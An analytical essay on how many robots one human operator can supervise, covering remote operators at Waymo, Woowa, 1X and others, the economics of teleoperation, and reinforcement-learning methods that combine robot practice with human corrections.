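The reward is the number of completed tasks, and the 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps. In simulation, with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The robots were learning to walk on two legs, walk on four legs or turn a cube in a four-fingered hand. Fully trained policies stood in for the human supervisors.

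They also varied the number of supervisors. A single supervisor could do little except reset robots, because the robots failed faster than one person could reset them. In the walking tasks, the fleet completed more with each increase in supervisors, but only slightly more with 50 than with 25, and 10 supervisors gave the highest return on effort.

The priority method did less well on harder and more realistic tests. Hoque and colleagues ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps without teleoperation. The hand policy trained with randomly assigned supervisors succeeded 7,360 times, compared with 6,033 for the one trained with the priority method. On four real robot arms pushing blocks, with two people helping, the priority method beat the alternatives only slightly. Hoque and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a person may choose any of several equally good pushes, which leaves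 the policy uncertain about which to copy even when it needs no help.

Return on human effort also leaves out the cost of paying supervisors while they wait. It divides the average reward per robot by the average time each supervisor spends helping, so doubling the staff without changing the total amount of help or the results would double the score. Hoque and colleagues also assume that people switch between robots instantly and always understand the situation, the two assumptions that the drone study gives most reason to doubt.

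*Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song et al., 2025), from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, describes a more recent system that uses a VLA for real household and factory tasks. People divide each task into steps, such as picking up the bread and placing it. A monitor called Task Sentinel, built from a small vision-language model, judges from the current camera images whether the step is complete. If it is, the robot goes on to the next step, but if a time limit runs out first, the robot pauses and calls for help.

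Wang and colleagues trained the monitor to recognize success because robots fail in many ways, and those ways change as the policy improves, while a finished step always looks much the same. However, the robot may keep failing until the time runs out, and such a monitor would be slow to catch a robot about to break something.

When the operator responds, the robot can rewind through up to its last three seconds of movement. The operator then demonstrates how to continue, and training uses these demonstrations to improve the fragile moments, usually the end of a grasp, a press or an insertion. In sandwich making, a policy that started with a 20% success rate scored 0.69 when the operator corrected it from wherever it had failed, against 0.50 with rewinding. For a policy that started at 80%, rewinding did better, at 0.91 against 0.84. Apparently a weak policy needs to learn how to recover,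 while a strong one gains more from learning to succeed on the first attempt.

Wang and colleagues tested the whole method on making a sandwich, inserting a connector, heating food in a microwave and typing on a small keyboard. Its final score, the average share of steps completed, was 0.93. With the same number of recordings, ordinary demonstrations reached 0.38, and demonstrations in which a second person kept disturbing the objects reached 0.53. On average, the method needed 44.5% as many recorded frames as ordinary demonstrations to reach the same score.

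In a smaller test of fan-out, one operator supervised two robots making sandwiches, with policies that succeeded 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. Interventions took up 47%, 39% and 27% of the frames, respectively. Wang and colleagues measured collection efficiencies of 1.86, 1.90 and 1.92, where 2.0 would mean that neither robot ever waited for the operator.

These results are encouraging about queues but provide little evidence about large fleets. By the fan-out formula, a person could supervise about two robots at the 47% figure and fewer than four at the 27% figure. The efficiency measure subtracts only the time between a call for help and the response. The time a robot spends failing before its limit runs out still counts as productive, so with an efficiency of 1.9, the pair did not necessarily make 1.9 times as many sandwiches as one robot. In the early rounds, when the policy was poor,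 the data collectors mostly watched one robot each.

*ARMADA* (2025) describes a system that tries to detect failure directly. Its detector computes a score from the policy's internal representations and uses successful attempts to set an alarm threshold. The system sends an idle operator to any robot whose score crosses that threshold. Over several rounds of retraining, it raised success rates more than fourfold and cut the share of human intervention by more than half, compared with earlier methods that needed full-time supervision. These improvements come from both better detection and better training data, so they do not show how many robots one person could supervise with the detector alone.

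### What an operator costs

1X's *NEO Home Robot Order Today* offers its home humanoid by subscription at $499 a month, or about $16.60 a day. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that would pay for about 50 minutes of an operator's time each day, even if 1X spent the entire fee on operators and nothing on the robot, repairs or customer support.

If the robot does two hours of chores a day and needs a person 3.6% of the time, the operator works for about four minutes, which costs $1.44. If it needs a person 47% of the time, like the weakest sandwich policy, the operator works for 56 minutes and the fee does not cover the wage.

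These figures count only the minutes spent helping, but the company also has to pay people while they wait for a robot to need help. A person on call for 20 robots costs $1 per robot per hour, so twelve hours of cover a day would cost $12 per robot, nearly three-quarters of the fee, even on days when nothing went wrong. That $1 an hour is much easier to afford for a warehouse robot that packs orders throughout a shift than for a home robot that stands still for most of the day.

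Appointments reduce the cost of having operators available, because a company can fill their days in advance. On its product page for *NEO*, 1X offers a scheduled "Expert Mode", in which an employee remotely supervises chores that the robot does not know. But the operator presumably attends to one robot throughout the appointment, so the 50-minute limit applies in full. Many households may also want the same hours.

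The operator's location could change the result by a factor of ten. About 60 workers in Manila monitor robots that restock shops in Tokyo and earn $250 to $315 a month, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, which summarizes reporting by Rest of World. At 160 hours a month, that is $1.60 to $2 an hour, so $16.60 would pay for more than eight hours. Operators cost more than their wages, but at these rates a company could afford a fan-out close to one for part of the day. Low wages make Crowe's plan to sell robots as bodies for remote workers more plausible and reduce the financial pressure to make the robots autonomous.

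### The long tail of failures

One person can supervise more robots as the robots fail less often, so the next question is how much correction it takes to reduce failures. Ultra describes order packing as a "long tail" of problems, in which workflows, items, soft packaging and machinery vary too much for traditional automation. A few kinds of failure are common and many are rare.

As an illustration, suppose that the k-th most common kind of failure has a frequency proportional to 1/k², and that each correction permanently removes the most common kind that remains. After n corrections, the total frequency of the remaining failures is roughly proportional to 1/n, so halving it requires doubling the total number of corrections. A hundred corrections would reduce the frequency of failures to about 0.6% of its original level.

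If the frequencies fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/k^1.5, the share of failures that remains is roughly proportional to 1/√n. Halving it takes four times as many corrections. A hundred corrections leave 7.6% of the original failures, and reducing that to 0.6% would take about 16,000. A company could find out which case is closer to its own by counting its logged interventions by cause.

Robots also have to run long enough for rare failures to happen. If people correct each kind of failure the first time it occurs, halving the failure rate takes about four times as many robot-hours in the 1/k² case and eight times as many in the 1/k^1.5 case. Someone has to be available throughout those hours, so finding a rare failure can take far more supervision time than correcting it.

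Fewer corrections are needed if each one fixes several kinds of failure, but the improvement is perhaps smaller than one would expect. In the 1/k^1.5 case, removing 1,000 kinds takes 1,000 corrections, or 100 if each correction removes ten kinds. The next halving still requires four times as many corrections in total, 400 instead of 4,000. To avoid this fourfold increase, each correction would have to remove more and more kinds of failure as training goes on, for example because the policy is learning a general way to recover. Ultra's experience hints at this. It reports that Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.6, has a wider range of recovery strategies in unusual cases and chooses among them better, but gives no measurements.

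A growing fleet can need as many supervisors as before even when its robots fail less often. If a company has 1,000 robots that each need one minute of help an hour, together they need 1,000 minutes of help an hour, which would keep about 17 people fully occupied. If the company halves the failure rate and doubles the fleet, it still needs about 17 people, although each person now covers twice as many robots and supervision costs half as much per robot.

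In the long-tail illustration, failure rates would fall more slowly than that. If a company keeps doubling its fleet at regular intervals, its total robot-hours also double each time. Each doubling then cuts the failure rate by about 29% in the 1/k² case and 21% in the 1/k^1.5 case. Fan-out improves as a result, but the number of people needed still grows by 41% or 59%. After ten doublings, the fleet would be about 1,000 times as large and would need 32 times as many people in the first case and about 100 times as many in the second.

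New tasks make the problem harder because each one has its own failures. If nothing a robot learns on one task helps with another, a fleet ten times as large that does ten times as many tasks spends no more hours on each task than before, so its failure rate does not fall and it needs ten times as many people. Whether a generalist fleet does better than this depends on how much corrections transfer between tasks, which the earlier experiments did not establish.

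Each new task may also begin with a fan-out close to one, as happened with the data collectors working on Genie Centurion. Suppose 90 of a company's 100 robots do familiar work with one person for every 20 robots, while the other ten are learning new tasks with one person each. The familiar work takes 4.5 people and the new tasks take ten, so the fleet needs 14.5 people, an overall fan-out of about seven. Doubling the fan-out on the familiar work would save about two people, while halving the time that robots spend learning new tasks would save about five.

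## How companies use remote operators in deployed robots

Robot companies seldom publish how many remote operators they employ or how many robots each operator covers. Instead, they publish autonomy rates and percentage drops in interventions. One company reports the share of time its robots work alone, another reports the share of distance, and some don't specify what their percentage is of.

### Laundry and order packing

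Weave reports autonomy as a share of total working time. In the account it wrote for Physical Intelligence, Weave says this share rose significantly when its laundry robots switched from the model π0.5 to π0.6, but it shows the change only on a chart without exact values.

Weave also counts interventions per full load, which halved when Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to pretraining. Weave gives no exact counts for this either, but the chart's axis runs to 20, so the number probably started above ten and ended above five.

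A robot's autonomy rate can be very different when measured by time than by jobs. Suppose an operator steps in eight times during every 30-minute load, for ten seconds each time, which is the length of the longest fix eWeek describes. The autonomy rate would be over 95% by time but zero by jobs, because the robot would never finish a load without help.

The number of interventions also depends on how neat the folds must be, because Weave's specialists step in until the result is presentable. A laundromat that accepted rougher folds would need fewer interventions with the same policy.

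Ultra's 96.4% autonomy figure comes from one full shift at a customer's warehouse, which Ultra filmed continuously. Ultra does not say whether the figure is a share of time or of orders. If it is a share of time, a person would have been in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

If it means orders, the operator's workload depends on how long each problem takes. Ultra's throughput chart covers 125 to 175 items an hour. At 150 single-item orders an hour, about 43 orders in the shift would have needed help. At the 30 seconds per problem assumed earlier, helping with them would take the operator more than 21 minutes. A company is also likely to publish one of its better shifts.

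Ultra trains its next model on its remote operators' takeovers. It reports that π0.6 has made the remote team less tired, but does not report that the team has shrunk. Ultra is also expanding toward hundreds of deployments, so the same people could soon cover more robots.

### 1X's scheduled experts

Customers can reserve 1X's humanoid NEO with a $200 deposit, according to Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026). Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes 1X's promise that NEO "works autonomously by default". Customers can book Expert Mode for unfamiliar chores, and 1X describes these sessions as "helping NEO learn while getting the job done". Owners can also drive the robot themselves with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset, which would make them unpaid operators.

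Appointments with remote operators suit chores that NEO has never learned. They do little to help when it makes a mistake during a chore it knows, such as dropping a bowl while unloading the dishwasher. Unless 1X also keeps operators on call, the owner has to deal with the problem.

1X planned to deliver the first NEO robots to private customers in the United States by the end of 2026 but had not specified which functions would work without human help, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. There seem to be no public accounts yet from customers with a NEO at home. 1X also gives no figure for the share of time or chores that NEO handles autonomously.

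The best public evidence, now a year old, comes from October 2025, when The Wall Street Journal tested 1X's NEO robot and an operator in another room controlled it using a virtual-reality headset. The reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that 1X had labelled two scenes as autonomous, one of NEO answering the door and one of it putting away dishes. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, replied that the company hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026 but had chosen not to promise it. Early buyers should probably still expect an operator, as an October article in Компьютерра suggests.

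Token Runner reports that the humanoid maker Figure counts more strictly, marking an attempt as failed if a person had to step in for safety. When Figure tested its robot in 30 homes it had never seen, the robot succeeded in 56% of attempts after pretraining on video of people and in 9% without it. Because these are shares of attempts in a test, they don't show how many staff a paid service would need.

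Promotional videos reveal little about how companies use remote operators. Token Runner checked ten videos from six robot makers and found only three, all from Figure, that stated the robot was working autonomously.

### Delivery robots in Seoul

Sidewalk delivery is an easier task than household work, since the robot mostly has to reach an address without hitting anything. Companies have also run delivery robots commercially long enough to show what happens to the operators as the robots improve.

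The best-known figure, 99.2% autonomy in Seoul, comes from an announcement by Woowa Brothers, which runs the Korean food-delivery platform Baemin. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports the announcement. The figure is the share of distance traveled without human help, although the headline describes it as a share of journeys. A robot that needed a person for 16 meters of every two-kilometer delivery would score 99.2% without ever completing a delivery alone.

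Woowa's other figures are more useful for estimating staffing. The service began in February 2025 with four robots and now has more than 20. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level. The distance the robots drive on their own has risen from 56 kilometers a month to more than 7,000, and the average distance per order has risen by 17%. The robots therefore probably make a little over 100 times as many deliveries a month as they did at first, which implies that monthly interventions have risen about thirteenfold.

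The number of operators on duty does not seem to have risen as the fleet grew. At first one operator could oversee two or three robots, so the original four robots needed about two operators. One operator can now oversee more than 20, which is roughly the whole fleet.

Woowa attributes this to a change in how operators work. They used to watch every robot continuously, but now the software assigns them a task only when a robot needs help. Before the change, operators presumably spent most of their time watching, as the operator did in the screwdriver experiment, so they had plenty of spare capacity.

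The ratio of one operator to 20 robots is less impressive than it looks because the robots are idle for much of the day. If 20 robots work 14 hours a day and drive a total of 7,000 kilometers a month, each covers about 0.8 kilometers an hour, which takes about ten minutes at a walking pace of five kilometers an hour. On average, only three or four of the 20 would be moving at once. If there were enough orders to keep them all moving, the operator could face up to six times as many requests.

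류 (2026), in *배민 배달로봇 '딜리', AI로 골목길 배우고 가상도로서 실력 검증*, reports that Woowa trains on data its robots collect on real roads and tests their driving on virtual roads first, which has shortened outdoor testing by 40%. It is unclear whether Woowa gives extra weight to the moments when an operator took over, as Sirius does.

Kim Byung-oh, who heads Woowa's robotics laboratory, said in the interview *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* (전, 2026) that the robots handled about 99% of their driving and that the company is now working to reduce the rest, including in bad weather. Customers currently have to come down to the ground floor to collect their orders. Woowa also wants its robots to ride elevators and deliver to apartment doors, which would add new kinds of failures.

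In the United States, Serve Robotics operates more than 2,000 sidewalk robots. It recently replaced hand-coded navigation rules with a single learned policy. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the change cut supervisor interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places. Rojas does not give the unit for the interventions. If Serve counts them per kilometer, a robot that needs a third fewer but drives 50% faster needs just as many per hour, so the operator is as busy as before.

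Some of the help comes from unpaid bystanders. Rojas cites researchers who studied online videos of delivery robots and found seven pedestrians pushing a stuck robot. An intervention rate based on the operators' logs would miss this help.

### Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo's driverless taxis provide the largest test of whether robots can eventually operate without human help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent.

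Waymo's remote agents advise its cars and do not drive them, according to the company's letter to US Senator Edward Markey (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request, which goes to an available agent with the right certification. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the car dirty or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car decides whether to follow the advice, and the agent returns to the pool. The process takes seconds, and the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers.

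Companies can share operators over long distances more easily when the operators advise the car instead of steering it. A signal takes about 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an operator abroad, so sending an image and getting a steering command back would take about half a second. That is a long delay for someone steering through traffic, but it matters much less when the car stays in control and can reject a suggestion if the road has changed.

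Waymo's remote agents work less than two minutes per ride on average, including the time they spend waiting for requests, while a taxi driver has to be there for the whole trip. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and in February Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Covering 70 positions at all hours takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week, before accounting for holidays and sick leave.

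The ratio of 43 to 1 has the same weakness as Woowa's. Some of the 3,000 cars are always charging, parked or under repair, so each agent covers fewer working cars than the ratio suggests. Waymo treats its operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential, although it published the numbers of agents and cars.

Waymo counts all its passenger miles as fully autonomous, even with 70 agents at work, because the agents never steer. Weave could claim 100% autonomy under the same definition if its specialists could fix a garment by telling the robot which corner to pick up.

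Waymo also keeps confidential how often its cars request remote help. It told Senator Edward J. Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially and that it expected the decline to continue. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles request help, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Waymo served six cities in February and was deploying cars to 15 by August, where they kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). By the end of November the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars. Waymo recalled all of them after some had driven into closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

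Both faults point to a limit of this arrangement. Nobody at Waymo continuously watches the cars, so an agent can help only when a car detects that it might need help. A car that makes a mistake with high confidence may never request it. Of the three jobs described earlier, Waymo has kept rescue but given up continuous safety supervision.

The agents can also be wrong. Markey's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an agent. Waymo had told Markey that its cars can reject unsuitable advice, but this car did not.

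It is less clear whether the cars also learn from the agents. Waymo told Markey that it logs every interaction and uses the logs for audits and safety reviews, but did not mention training on them.

Waymo's competitors work in similar ways, with differences that affect staffing. Tesla's remote operators also respond to requests, but as a last resort they can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour, which saves sending someone to fetch it. Amazon-owned Zoox monitors how busy its operators are and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary, so a shortage of operators can directly limit the number of cars on the road.

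### The operators' work

An operator's daily work depends on what the company needs, and teaching robots can be very repetitive. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day operating a humanoid robot to pour the same cup of coffee, producing training data.

Remote rescue work resembles call center work. According to the letters from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo evaluates its agents on correctness and speed. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain. Shifts run day and night, including one from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., and agents may not bring personal devices onto the operations floor. They can log out when tired, and the system reassigns their work. Tesla's operators typically do 7.5 hours of active work per shift, with two 15-minute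 breaks and a half-hour lunch, for at most five days in a row.

About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, as do the people who monitor shop robots in Tokyo. A team in the United States handles Waymo's most complex work, such as dealing with collisions and the police. Waymo's agents in the Philippines need a Philippine driver's license but not an American one, which Senator Markey's office considers a safety risk.

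Regulation could soon raise the cost of these jobs. In a March press release, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced planned legislation on where remote operators may work, what qualifications they need, how much signal delay is allowed and what companies must report. Rules like these would apply no matter how rarely the cars needed help.

### Staff per robot and total staff

Better robots and better software for assigning operators reduce the number of operators per robot. Woowa went from one operator for every two or three robots to one for more than 20. But regulation can keep companies from reducing staff. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three driverless cars, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, according to a commentary that Human Progress quotes. They have since loosened the rule, but while it applied, halving the help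 each car needed would not have reduced the number of operators required.

Woowa's total number of operators on duty also seems to have fallen, since each operator covers at least seven times as many robots as before and the fleet has grown only about fivefold. This is better than in the earlier long-tail illustration, where a fivefold larger fleet would need two to three times as many operators.

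However, much of Woowa's gain came from no longer paying people to watch robots that were working properly, and a company can make that change only once. Kim expects the business to become profitable with 2,000 to 3,000 robots across the country. If each operator still covered 20 robots, Woowa would need 100 to 150 operators on duty at a time, whereas one can now cover nearly the whole fleet.

Remote operators are also only part of the staff. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) summarizes two studies from George Washington University. In the more recent one, Leah Kaplan, Zoe Szajnfarber and John Paul Helveston found that automating taxis divides some of the work among several roles, merges other tasks into new jobs and adds jobs to support the automated system. Much of this work grows with the fleet, because cars need cleaning, charging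 and repairs however rarely they need remote advice.

The earlier study, a cost model that drew on interviews with 27 experts, estimated that robotaxis would need 57% to 76% fewer frontline workers than conventional taxis. If that is right, a robotaxi service would have to grow to between 2.3 and 4.2 times the size of the taxi service it replaced to employ as many frontline workers. Lower prices might produce that much extra demand, but Salvador notes that robotaxi rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in the United States and China.

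Waymo could provide the clearest evidence by updating its February figure of about 70 agents on duty. Its fleet has grown by half since then. If about 105 agents are now on duty, each still covers the same number of cars, and the drop in requests per mile has not yet reduced staffing per car. If there are still about 70, each covers about 64 cars, and the company has grown without adding agents. Only a number below 70 would mean the total has fallen.

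## What corrections add to reinforcement learning

A policy can learn by imitating a robot's own successful attempts, but imitating the failed ones would teach it to repeat the failures. Reinforcement learning (RL) can use both, because the policy learns from the scored outcomes of its attempts. In principle, a robot could keep getting better this way without anyone showing it what to do.

Several of the strongest RL results on real robots come from systems that also use human corrections. If corrections only speed up early training, people can intervene less as a policy improves, but if practice cannot replace corrections, every new task will need a person to provide them.

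### How RECAP learns from a robot's attempts

Physical Intelligence, whose models run Weave's and Ultra's robots, developed a method called RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"). In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) use it to improve VLAs that fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso.

Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained VLA on demonstrations of one task. They then go through the following steps, once or several times:

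1. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. It works alone in some attempts. In others, an expert watches and takes over when it makes a mistake.
2. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Engineers train a value function, a network that predicts from the camera images how many steps remain until the robot finishes. For failed attempts, the training target is a very large number of steps.
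4. Software uses these predictions to mark each of the robot's actions as positive or negative, depending on how much progress followed it.
5. Engineers train the policy on all the recordings, good and bad, with each action's mark as an extra piece of text: "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".

When the robot returns to work, its input always contains the positive mark, so the policy makes the kind of movement that accompanied good progress in the recordings.

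The robot takes 50 steps a second, and RECAP compares predictions one second apart. Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 remaining steps. If everything goes as expected, it should predict 950 a second later. If it predicts 930 instead, the robot's action gained 20 steps, and if it predicts 980, the action lost 30. Researchers call this gain or loss the advantage:

advantage = steps remaining now − steps remaining 50 steps later − 50

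The cutoff between positive and negative does not have to be zero. In *π*0.6*, the first version of the same paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) usually set it so that about 40% of the robot's own actions counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the starting policy was reliable but slow, they let only about 10% count, so that the policy would favor its most efficient movements.

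The value function also helps identify which movement caused a failure. Physical Intelligence's blog post on its π*0.6 method (2025) describes a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled coffee basket, at the wrong angle and later struggles to insert it. Labeling the whole attempt a failure does not show that the grasp caused it. A good value function predicts a longer time to completion as soon as the robot grasps the portafilter badly, so the grasp gets the negative mark.

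RECAP marks every action in a human correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts, on the assumption that the expert's movements were good.

### Results with and without corrections

RECAP improved throughput, the number of successful tasks per hour, on everything that Amin and colleagues tried. The mix of practice and corrections varied from task to task:

| Task | Attempts by the robot alone | Attempts with corrections | Result |
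|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput rose 50% |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | Throughput doubled |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled and failures roughly halved |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled and failures roughly halved |
| T-shirt with the collar facing up | About 1,000 | 658 | 97% success |

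The T-shirt result is the best evidence that practice alone can improve a VLA. Four robots shared the 300 attempts in each round, which is only about four hours of work per robot even if every attempt took the full 200 seconds allowed. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robots faster. Progress on boxes was less steady, as throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

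Amin and colleagues describe the data for the collar experiment inconsistently, so it is unclear whether the experiment is further evidence for practice alone. They laid a shirt flat in a way that often led the policy to fold it with the collar facing down, and RECAP removed this failure almost completely. They write that the policy learned entirely from the robot's own attempts, 600 in each of two rounds. In an appendix to the 2025 version, however, they list 658 attempts with corrections among the data they collected for this experiment. They may have left these out of the training, but they do not say so. In the same appendix, they describe the 600 box attempts per round as demonstrations, while in the main text they call them autonomous.

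The tasks in the table differ too much to show that corrections turn a 50% gain into a doubling. The policy for T-shirts and shorts, which received no corrections during practice, needed them least because it already succeeded almost every time before practice began. Most of its possible improvement was in speed. The researchers did not correct it because they found it hard to give useful corrections as it approached the speed of the expert operators.

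The 2026 version adds one comparison, on the T-shirts and shorts task. Amin and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations and corrections without the robot's own attempts, and it did worse than a policy trained on all three. The robot's own attempts therefore add something that corrections lack. The comparison cannot show what corrections add to those attempts, because no policy in it learned from the attempts without corrections. It is also unclear how many corrections the comparison included, since the 2025 appendix says that this task had none. Amin and colleagues say that the relative value of corrections and the robot's own attempts depends on the task and that combining them generally works best, but they give no figures.

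Box assembly would be a good task for the missing test. Engineers could give one copy of the starting policy 960 attempts on its own and another copy the original mix of 600 and 360, then compare the results and the hours of human work. The first copy would still require some human work, because people also label the outcomes and return the objects to their starting positions. Researchers are trying to automate both jobs.

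### Large mistakes and fine details

Amin and colleagues think that corrections fix large mistakes and show the policy solutions it would rarely find by itself, while practice improves speed and the finer details of a movement.

They give three reasons why corrections cannot fix every problem with a policy. A takeover interrupts the robot mid-movement, even experts vary in how well they correct, and a person who takes over for a few seconds can do little about a policy that is slightly too slow throughout. The DAgger guarantee described earlier does not account for these problems because it assumes an expert who always supplies a good action.

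Practice has the opposite weakness, because RECAP's positive and negative marks only rank actions that appear in the recordings. Physical Intelligence's box-building robot, for example, sometimes picks up several flattened boxes that have stuck together and has to put the extra ones back. If it never put any back in its attempts, there would be no such action to mark as positive. Random variation in the policy's movements might eventually produce one, but a person can demonstrate it the first time the problem occurs. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP explores little on its own and relies on such variation and on human interventions to find new solutions.

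### What practice alone would cost

Unguided practice can be slow. Suppose a task has ten stages and a policy gets each one right a quarter of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts (4^10 = 1,048,576). If the only feedback is whether the whole attempt succeeded, the policy learns nothing from nearly all of those attempts.

One robot working day and night would take about 694 days to make a million one-minute attempts. A hundred robots could finish in a week, but somebody would still have to reset the objects after each attempt. At 20 seconds per reset, that is about 5,600 hours of work, or nearly three years for one full-time employee, regardless of the number of robots.

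A pretrained VLA starts well ahead. If it gets each of the ten stages right 80% of the time, it completes about one attempt in nine and has successes to learn from on the first day. Practice is still slow when a single stage is very hard. If the policy gets nine stages right 90% of the time and the tenth only 1% of the time, it succeeds about once in 258 attempts, or about once every four hours. A person who takes over at the hard stage can provide a good example in every attempt that reaches it. Corrections help most at stages that the policy almost never gets right, and better pretraining should leave fewer of those.

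An earlier system, HIL-SERL, shows how much people can help a policy that starts with very little. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. It trains a small network on one task at a time, such as inserting a memory card into a computer motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf or fitting a timing belt over two pulleys. For each task, the researchers recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations and trained a classifier to recognize success from camera images. The robot then practiced while a person watched and corrected it, frequently at first and less often as it improved.

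Training took between one and two and a half hours for every task except the timing belt, which took six. The resulting policies succeeded in 100% of tests. Policies trained by imitation on the same amount of human data succeeded in 49.7% on average and took 1.8 times as long to complete a task.

Luo and colleagues built on SERL, a system that used demonstrations but no corrections, and concluded that corrections are crucial on tasks that are hard to learn from scratch. They also found that policies improved faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. If the person keeps taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, the value function overestimates the situations that came before the takeovers, and training can become unstable.

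One of their tasks needed no live corrections. The robot used a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower, a movement too fast for anyone to correct. After 30 demonstrations and 75 minutes of practice, it succeeded every time. Each attempt is one short movement, so the robot quickly finds out whether it worked. It wouldn't get such quick feedback on a task with many stages.

HIL-SERL is good evidence that a person can gradually stop correcting a policy as it learns one task. It is weaker evidence about generalist policies, because each new task started with a new network, new demonstrations and a new period of frequent corrections. Corrections also declined partly because the training procedure called for fewer as the policy improved, so their number does not independently measure how much help the policy still needed.

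### Faster than the person who taught it

The evidence that practice improves speed is stronger. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) used RL on the most precise stages of four tasks: driving a tiny screw, threading a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable and plugging in a charger. A VLA can usually pick up the screwdriver but struggles to line it up with the screw.

Retraining the whole VLA after each attempt would be too slow, so the researchers kept it unchanged. They trained a small network to compress the VLA's internal representation of the scene into one short list of numbers, the RL token. Two other small networks use this token: a critic, which predicts how well a movement will turn out, and an actor, which adjusts the movement that the VLA proposes. Training rewards the actor for movements that the critic predicts will turn out well, and penalizes it by an amount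 that grows with the square of the distance from the VLA's proposal. The penalty keeps the robot's experiments close to movements that already make sense.

In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the hardest stages ran up to three times as fast after 15 minutes to five hours of robot data per task. Success on the screw stage rose from 20% to 65%. On the Ethernet task, the trained policy's median attempt took 1.3 seconds. Expert teleoperators took 2.9 seconds and the original VLA took 4.6. Half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than every human demonstration.

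The VLA tended to approach the port, back off, readjust and try again. After RL, the robot usually inserted the plug in one movement. If the plug caught, the robot pressed on it with a slight wiggle that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

Xu and colleagues also trained the VLA on only the corrections from the same sessions, in the style of DAgger. On the Ethernet task, this version succeeded about as often as the RL token method but gained much less speed, because imitation copies the pace of the people who provide the examples. HIL-SERL failed to learn the task from the same amount of data. It chooses one movement at a time, so a single success label at the end has to inform hundreds of choices. The RL token method chooses ten movements at once, so the label has to inform fewer choices.

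Like the RECAP comparison, this experiment shows what practice adds to corrections, but not the reverse. Xu and colleagues removed four components of their design one at a time, but human corrections were not among them. People were also involved throughout. They recorded one to ten hours of demonstrations per task, decided during training when the small networks should take over from the VLA, labeled every outcome and stepped in when the robot got stuck. The 15 minutes of Ethernet data took two hours to collect, mostly because of resets and other overhead, so the 15-minute figure understates the training time.

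### When the corrections are poor

If a policy can become better than its teacher, treating every correction as correct, as RECAP does, will eventually hold it back. Two 2026 studies found that this can happen early in training.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, asked eight people to supervise a simulated robot on three tasks and recorded when they took over and what they did. People stepped in when the robot had made no progress for a while, rather than in response to single bad movements. Their corrections were worse than their demonstrations, and worse than what the trained policy eventually did in the same situations. One reason is that a task can have several good solutions, so a person may steer the robot toward grasping an object from the left when the policy is learning to grasp it from the right.

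The Q-OIL method uses corrections as hints about where to explore. Every action in a correction earns a small bonus on top of the normal reward, which encourages the policy to try similar actions. As the person intervenes less, the bonus affects training less, and the policy can settle on whatever works best.

Giving corrections a simple bonus could teach the policy to get into trouble. RL makes an action more valuable if it leads to a valuable situation, so the bonus would also raise the value of the mistakes that prompted the corrections. Q-OIL avoids this by training two value functions, one with the bonus and one without. The policy follows the first, but both calculate the value of later situations from the second, so the bonus does not raise the value of earlier mistakes.

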